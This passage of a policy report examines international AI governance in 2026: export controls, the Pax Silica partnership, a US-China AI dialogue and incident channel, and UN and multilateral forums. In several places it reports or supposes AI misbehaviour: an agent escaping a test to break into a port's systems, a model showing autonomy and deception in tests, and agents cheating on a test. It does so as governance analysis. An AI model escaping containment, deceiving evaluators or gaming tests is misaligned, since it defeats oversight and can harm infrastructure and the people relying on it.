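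The great powers share an interest in safe flying, but their interests in regulating AI diverge, as Trager and colleagues point out. To support trade penalties, they cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. That is encouraging, but the result may arise because states find it easier to attach trade penalties to rules they already want to keep.

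### The June suspension

The United States can already cut other countries off from models and chips without an international agreement. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 publicly only three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

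The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this order as the first known use of export controls of its kind. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. The government did not publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

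Anthropic attributed the order to a "misunderstanding". It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers, according to the British broadcaster LBC (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that customers who used the models to find and fix security flaws were frustrated.

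The order came ten days after Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to organisations in Europe such as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The US government lifted it on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey judge that the stated reason for the order "proved overstated" in *Access is Not Safety*, a post published by Uppsala University.

The suspension may have been a sensible precaution, since an overseer would want someone to act within days if a safeguard had really failed. But it did nothing to encourage good behaviour abroad, because no foreign government had broken a rule and none could regain access by complying.

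Let *e* be the chance that a state loses access despite keeping the rules. Only the extra risk from cheating deters it, so the compliance condition becomes (*d* − *e*) × *P* ≥ *G*. With *d* at 25% and *e* at 15%, the minimum penalty needed in the first example rises from 0.8 to 2. If *e* is as high as *d*, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

### Pax Silica

The American-led Pax Silica partnership looks more like a club. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Counts differ by one, perhaps because reports disagree on how many parties joined at the June summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward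 AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten.

The EU joined at that summit. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists more secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business among the reasons for joining. Such benefits make a club worth joining, but members don't have to test frontier models or report incidents to get them. Thirty-five countries have also signed a separate statement on AI, which according to MLex commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Pax Silica would have to change direction before it could become a safety club.

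They would have strong bargaining power if they succeeded, because the members include countries that make or design essential parts of the chip supply. One is the Netherlands, home of ASML. However, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe weakens its bargaining power by lacking a coherent semiconductor policy.

When India joined Pax Silica in February, the American official Jacob Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). He was promoting the partnership as a way to reduce reliance on China. Signing did not protect India from the June order, which shut Indian users out of two American models.

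### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's newest chip rule appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later. The department's export control bureau says the rule should stop restricted users from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could previously rent them in a country such as Malaysia.

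Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier for the sample treaty rule, that many chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run requires.

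The limit also applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work among connected sites. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers are expected to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. Chips installed years ago can need a new authorisation if their use changes, and data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. The suppliers' records could later help verify an international agreement, if Washington were willing to share them.

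The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government considers diversion likely. US-based buyers are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Department can add more countries.

When officials decide on a licence for one of the five countries, they consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well it works with American enforcement. According to The Vanguard USA, the department could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This is close to the certification plan, because a government judges other governments and trade depends on the result. But here one country sets the standard and judges everyone else, and the standard concerns where chips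 go rather than whether models are safe.

The pressure may already be having some effect. In the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, information treaty inspectors would also want.

Pax Silica members get less protection from the rule than one might expect. Singapore and Israel were both founders, yet Singapore is now on the list of five, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval. This treatment is defensible, because chips can leak through a friendly country as easily as through a hostile one, but it gives governments deciding whether to join a reason to question the value of membership.

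Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole, saying that the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Lawyers are less sure that the rule will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A data centre operator could argue in court that BIS still lacks that authority.

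Violations may also go undetected. In May, Quartz (2026) reported on a dispute over whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. A rule covering every data centre in the world will be harder to police than one covering chip shipments.

### Can the same lever work on China?

Threatening to withhold chips has less effect on a country that already can't buy most of them. To use chips to support an agreement with China, the United States would have to offer more of them for compliance and take them away for cheating.

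Attaching conditions to chip exports has a limited precedent. Since January 2026, US officials have been able to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to China case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, testing by an independent American laboratory and checks on remote users. The Federal Register text also requires applicants to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. These conditions guard against diversion, but an international agreement could add safety tests or incident reports.

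Many American politicians would object, with some reason, that selling chips to a rival in exchange for a promise to follow the rules amounts to arming it. Chips cannot be taken back after delivery, so a state could collect several years' supply and then cheat. Smaller, regular shipments would limit the loss and give the buyer a reason to keep complying, because it would still want the next shipment.

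An agreement also has to restrain the United States, which its allies could not easily punish, even as a group. Europe could ban American models from its market or withhold chipmaking equipment, but either step would also do Europe serious harm. China could resume racing, the crude penalty described above. American compliance would therefore depend largely on American law and on the US government's view of the risk.

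### Joining, or finding another supplier

There is a good case for using chips as an inducement for countries other than China, because substitutes are scarce. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's. For a government that wants large data centres, a duty to report incidents would be a very small burden compared with losing its chip supply.

A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could download a Chinese open-weight model the same day, and no government could take it back. The substitute might be slightly weaker, but a hospital or bank may prefer it because it will stay available. It is unclear how many customers left for good after 18 days without service. If such suspensions became common, more would leave, and overseers would have less influence over the models those customers used.

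Each use of chip controls also gives others a reason to become less vulnerable to the next one. The previous American plan for worldwide chip licensing, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, drew protests from allies as well as industry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

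### The bridge-power proposal

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey see the June suspension as a reason for middle powers to build their own frontier models. They think a country like Sweden must now either depend on foreign models that another government may switch off, or use less AI and fall behind.

Under one proposal, countries described as "bridge powers" would form a multinational partnership and pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data. A few countries would start the partnership, and others could join as its institutions matured. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while another member provided more chips. Members would have guaranteed access to the resulting models and a say in how the partnership trained and tested them.

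Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think that influence matters because access does not make a model safe. Mythos 5, which Europe had been keen to get back, showed signs of autonomy and deception in tests in July. Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never seen such risks so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A partner could change how such a model is trained instead of only deciding whether to use it, as a customer does.

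Until recently, the partners would have needed one site with more electricity than any in Europe could supply. Spreading a training run across several countries would avoid that, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that nobody has demonstrated the most attractive methods of doing so at the scale of the largest frontier models. Europe also has only about a tenth as much computing power in operation as the United States, and pooling it would not increase the total.

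The partnership would probably still have to buy its chips from American companies, so Washington would keep its strongest source of leverage. The November rule even keeps many chips made abroad under American control. Members would avoid a suspension like the one in June, but the United States could still stop hardware sales to them. Dutch lithography machines might give them something to bargain with, if the Netherlands joined and was willing to use them that way.

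A partnership could improve safety or worsen it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that it would not favour safety by default but could choose a strategy outside the commercial race. It might instead become one more competitor, and in most versions of the race model described earlier, another competitor makes a disaster more likely. Training spread across several countries would also be harder for outsiders to monitor, unless the partners declared their sites and accepted inspections from the start.

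If the United States wants these countries in a common framework, it could promise that members who keep the rules will not lose access to models without notice and a published reason. Washington would want an emergency exception, which could allow it to suspend a model for a few days while the other members examined the evidence.

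## The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States has to negotiate with China because withholding chips gives it little leverage. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they had published very little about how either arrangement would work.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment but included no way to verify it. They did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

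AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. News of a planned AI dialogue came out in July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared losing the AI race.

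China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which the State Council also published.

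| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
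| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, SI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it has kept its own. The difference is harmless while the administration uses SI to mean all AI. If a later American government used the term in its older sense, for systems far beyond human ability, China might treat a network break-in by an ordinary AI agent as an incident when the United States did not.

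Both texts also leave "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for the channel in the trade talks. The possible subjects he has named include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

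The leaders seemed to want different things. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. According to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*, he also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, which sounds like a complaint about export controls.

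### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen nine days later.

The main news about AI came afterwards, in a television interview in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the same interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is narrower. If a commander approves an attack and drones then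 choose their own targets, the attack meets the second promise but probably breaks the first.

No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, as Global Times (2026) reports it, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but did not mention the military. The 2024 statement covers only nuclear weapons, but is better evidence of a shared commitment because both governments endorsed the same text.

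Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. A person with ten seconds to approve a target is "involved" in the decision but may not have time to disagree. Liao also said that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war were still lacking. Developing them would be a good task for the dialogue.

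The two leaders did not settle the argument over chips. Washington had issued its new chip rule three days before they met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chips.

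Published accounts of the meeting don't mention a separate session of AI experts or identify the offices that would run the incident channel. The presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could include such details.

Their next opportunity was the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Tariffs could take up much of that meeting, because the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. The incident channel came out of trade talks, so a new tariff dispute could also delay it.

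### An agent in a Chinese port

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a Chinese port. Engineers there notice something copying files faster than any person could and trying passwords for the cranes. The traffic comes from rented servers in Singapore.

The port reports the intrusion to China's cybersecurity authorities but can't tell which model is responsible, just as Hugging Face couldn't in July. The authorities may suspect an American agent because of its tools or methods, and a Chinese duty officer then calls an American one. The American officer probably doesn't know whose agent it is either, and has to ask each frontier developer to search its records. Without an arrangement that makes companies answer quickly, the American officer could do little more than take the call.

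China's first message could give the time of the intrusion, the network addresses involved, any files the agent left behind and whether the cranes are at risk. It need not explain how the port detected the agent or what else is on the network. The Americans would confirm receipt, perhaps within an hour, and follow up once they had found the developer. China would then need to know whether the agent had stopped, which files and passwords it had taken and where else it had been. The developer could keep the model's weights and training methods secret.

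Even these messages would reveal useful intelligence. China would learn what an unreleased American model can do, and the United States would learn about weaknesses in a Chinese port. The two sides should therefore agree on the contents of a first message beforehand, when neither is in a hurry.

The hardest part is judging whether the intrusion was an accident. An escaped agent might move through unrelated systems, some of them American, looking for something that only its test would reward. An attacker would be more likely to choose valuable targets and hide. But an agent being tested for hacking will also behave like a hacker, and an attacker can make a deliberate intrusion look accidental.

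A call from Washington before the port notices the agent would be evidence of an accident. For example, Chinese officials might initially consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They might also believe that the United States would report an accident this early 60% of the time, but would make a false report to cover an attack only 5% of the time. A call would then lower their estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). If the port found the agent first, their estimate would rise to about 70% (0.95 ÷ 1.35).

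The channel therefore makes the absence of a call look suspicious. That is a problem if developers are slow to notice their own accidents, and OpenAI may have needed 54 days to document the Medicare breach. If developers would report only 10% of accidents in time, a missing call should leave China's estimate at about 51%. Chinese officials who overestimated American monitoring could mistake an accident the developer hadn't noticed for an attack by the US government.

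A US-China channel for reporting AI accidents could also carry false reports. A US intelligence agency caught hacking a Chinese port's network could blame an escaped AI agent. If such false reports were as common as real ones, China couldn't tell from a call whether an intrusion was an accident. It could ask for logs and a chance to question the developer, which a spy would be reluctant to provide, but a state could forge the logs. The two countries also spy on each other's networks all the time, and neither will use the channel to disclose it.

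The channel could still give both sides time to investigate. They might agree that the victim can block the agent and disconnect machines immediately, but that neither government will retaliate for 24 hours. If the intrusion was an attack, this would give the attacker an extra day, so governments would probably insist on an exception for attacks that endanger lives.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

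People often compare the channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters.

A closer precedent for the port case is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Nuclear weapons are easier to cover, because a government knows which ones it owns and has officers guarding them. A government that has to warn of an AI incident may know less about it than a private company does, or may not know about it at all.

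A direct line is also useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel might be more reliable if duty officers and engineers used it for small incidents and regular drills, so that they could call without a political decision. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Officials would need to know in advance which line to use if an AI agent entered a military network.

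The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea barred ships from simulating attacks on each other, set rules for manoeuvring at close range and required advance warning of dangerous exercises. Naval officers met every year to go over what had gone wrong. The agreement put no limit on the size of either navy, which is probably one reason both countries accepted it.

A similar agreement on AI could require developers to test hacking agents in sealed environments and keep them away from hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems. Each agent could carry an identifying code that a victim could report through the channel. Engineers could review incidents once a year. These measures wouldn't slow AI development much, so they could appeal to two governments that don't want a slowdown.

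Unlike a ship, though, an agent may have no flag or captain. If a criminal in Europe runs a Chinese open-weight model on servers in Malaysia and attacks an American bank, it is unclear which government should answer for it. China could truthfully say that it had no control over the attack. An agent can also copy itself and change its methods, and may remove its identifying code. Officers in a naval confrontation may have some time to ask for instructions, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out how to cheat on their whole test within four hours.

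The maritime precedent also shows that politics can interrupt technical talks. The United States and China have had their own consultations on safety at sea since 1998, but China suspended them in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. An agreement on AI incidents could require the channel to stay open when other talks stop, although it could not force either government to answer.

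### Research that rivals could share

Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models raises the question of which technical subjects are safe to discuss with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examine this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They consider whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

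Verification research and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation between the United States and China. If the two countries design a monitoring device together, neither has to trust equipment that the other built alone. Joint work still carries some risk, because engineers who study how to protect a chip's records also learn how to attack them. The two countries could reduce this risk by working on a simple test device instead of the chips in their own data centres.

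Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as isolating a test or deciding when to stop one. An American laboratory could explain how it seals off an agent without revealing how it trained the agent. After the breaches of 2026, this seems the most urgent subject.

American and Chinese experts could compare how they evaluate models, including how many attempts they allow a model and how they detect one that is hiding its abilities. But if they exchanged the questions in a biological weapons test, they might show each other which steps are hardest and what information is missing. AI safety institutes could more safely compare results from a harmless test on a shared reference model.

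The line between safety and military research is not always clear. A method that makes an agent more reliable could prevent accidents in a laboratory and also make a weapon more dependable. The two governments will draw the line differently, but they could begin their dialogue with subjects that have little military value to either.

### Two countries first, or everyone

Supporters of starting with the United States and China can point out that little frontier development happens anywhere else, and that two governments can discuss secrets they would never reveal in a meeting of 190 governments. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks and then opened it to all other countries. More than a hundred joined, though China and France refused.

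Critics worry that the two powers will settle only the issues that matter to them. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. A bilateral agreement may also be weaker than other countries would have wanted, and the two powers may be unwilling to reopen it.

Preparations for the G20 summit gave this worry some support. In July, sources told Patrick (2026) that the United States had cut back the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Stan reports that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump said he expected 14 or 15 leaders from outside the group to attend "more or less without speaking" (translated from Dnews, *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*).

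The two governments also disagree about where their dialogue should lead. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak, but the White House rejects global governance altogether. Other countries therefore can't assume that a bilateral agreement would grow into a wider one the way the test ban did.

The case for the United States and China going first is good for limits on the most capable models, because no other group of countries could make them work. It is much weaker for incident reports and common tests. Australia can require incident reports from developers without waiting for China, and AI safety institutes already run tests together. Washington and Beijing could also make their channel useful to other countries with little effort. In the port example, the agent came through servers in Singapore and may have entered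 other networks there. The channel's rules could require whichever government learns of this to warn Singapore as well.

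## Forums that already exist

Singapore is not part of the dialogue between the United States and China, and neither is any other country whose networks an escaped agent might cross. These countries do belong to wider forums that discuss AI. Most of these forums can publish reports or declarations, but few can require a government to do anything.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | What it has produced | Where its power ends |
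|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving personally | What its reports contain | Preliminary report (July 2026), first brief (September) | No policy recommendations; no military AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, plus companies and civil society | Which topics to discuss | Geneva session, July 2026 | Ends in a summary by its chairs |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Binding measures against threats to peace | A debate with AI executives, September 2026 | Any permanent member's veto |
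| Call for Control | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | Nothing by itself | Three requests | Depends on others to act |
| Paris call | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | Voluntary joint work | A declaration, November 2026 | No timetable or sanctions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Cooperation among members | Its founding agreement | No evident power over developers |
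| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Joint statements | The Hiroshima code of conduct | No law, staff or penalties |
| OECD | Mostly rich democracies, without China | Recommendations; binding decisions if members agree | AI Principles, incident definitions | Its AI work is voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | European and some other states | Duties for states that ratify | A treaty, opened in 2024 | Exempts national security and much research |
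| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Declarations | Company pledges, a yearly scientific report | The next host can change the subject |

### The UN's scientists

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its records show that no country asked for a vote. Six months later, the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members, calling the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against them, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese members, the most that the rules allow from any one country.

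The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, calls for a yearly summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore report that tests often miss dangerous abilities, but it can't tell governments to require better tests. The resolution also excludes military AI from the panel's remit, so the panel can cover AI that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon but not AI that gives an army the same help.

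The UN's AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment and its biodiversity panel about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those cycles give outside experts time to review drafts. The AI panel's faster schedule makes sense, because a report that took six years would describe models that nobody used any more. But its reports will get less review, and its short briefs, the first of which came out on 21 September, get even less.

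Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden make a more serious criticism. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers cannot tell how the panel protects itself from companies or governments. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It includes no declarations of members' interests. It presents a "broad consensus" without showing where the 40 experts disagreed, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement. It also warns that developers carry out many of their own safety assessments, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

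Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. Some safeguards exist. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest to be nominated, and members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel says it had full discretion over the report's content. But the public cannot verify any of this. Publishing the declarations, the sums and the dissenting views would be easy and would deal with most of the complaint.

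A panel's independence from governments also makes its reports easier for them to reject. Governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which lets them weaken it but makes it awkward for them to reject the result later. The US government did not approve any of the AI panel's report, so it can easily ignore it.

### Two days of talks and a veto

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, meets for up to two days a year. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. Governments, companies, scientists and campaigners take part. In Geneva, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Each session ends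 with a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The summary does not commit governments to anything, because they do not have to agree to it.

The New York session could go a little further. Its co-chairs must consult governments and look for "common understandings" on what international AI governance should deal with first. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether to change or end the panel and the Dialogue. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States would need to win over many of the 117 governments that outvoted it. Funding may be a bigger worry, because the resolution gives the two bodies no new budget and asks donors to contribute.

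Of the UN bodies in this section, only the Security Council could impose rules on every country. To do so, it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. It used this power in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every state to make its AI developers report serious intrusions abroad.

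At the Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei spoke as invited experts, and the United States and China took the opposing positions described earlier. Because the two countries disagree and each has a veto, the Council is unlikely to write rules for AI soon. If they later agreed on a narrow rule in their own dialogue, the Council could extend it to all other countries within weeks, without waiting for 190 ratifications. Those countries might resent having so little say in it.

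### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Two days before that meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their appeal for controls on frontier models. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
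- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on what exists and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Press reports give 20, 21 or 22 signatory countries and disagree about whether France is one of them. The list on the Finnish president's site on 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two signatories, and the Commission, represented by its president, has one. There is also one each from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and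 the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. France, Britain, the United States and China are not on the list, which remains open to others.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text is much more cautious, since it refers to exploring the idea, which a government can do for years. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), but it is up to member states to start negotiations.

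The first request, that companies carry out mandatory testing, is also a little odd, because only governments can make a test mandatory, and the 20 countries could begin with their own markets. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, similarly objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that Europe and the United States could already enforce European AI law and their laws against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for chief executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

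Spielkamp is right that governments do not need to wait for a treaty, but he probably overestimates current law. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves out models that are still in testing, where the breaches of 2026 began. Hacking offences usually require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that OpenAI intended its agent to enter the Medicare portal. Governments would need new duties at home as well as better enforcement, and the call's second request is roughly about coordinating those duties.

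### The Paris call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting of about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, which produced the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Unlike the September appeal, its signatories include companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list of signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

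The signatories promise to develop a common way of assessing and managing risk, share information about serious incidents, and set up early warnings. Developers are to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation, and have a way of shutting models down. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that a public register would collect non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format that lets readers compare models. That would make the register more useful than the OECD's reporting form.

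Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The register does at least offer a simple test of whether the signatories meant it, since Martin-Bariteau will have been proved right if it is still empty in a year.

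The declaration's missing signatories matter as much as its lack of penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. According to the news site Arab 48, US Treasury Secretary Bessent attended the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those three countries are also absent from the Canadian list of signatories, though Global News counts Japan as an endorser. Britain may be saving its effort for 2027, when it chairs the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November that he would put AI at the forefront of that year's discussions.

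### China's organisation

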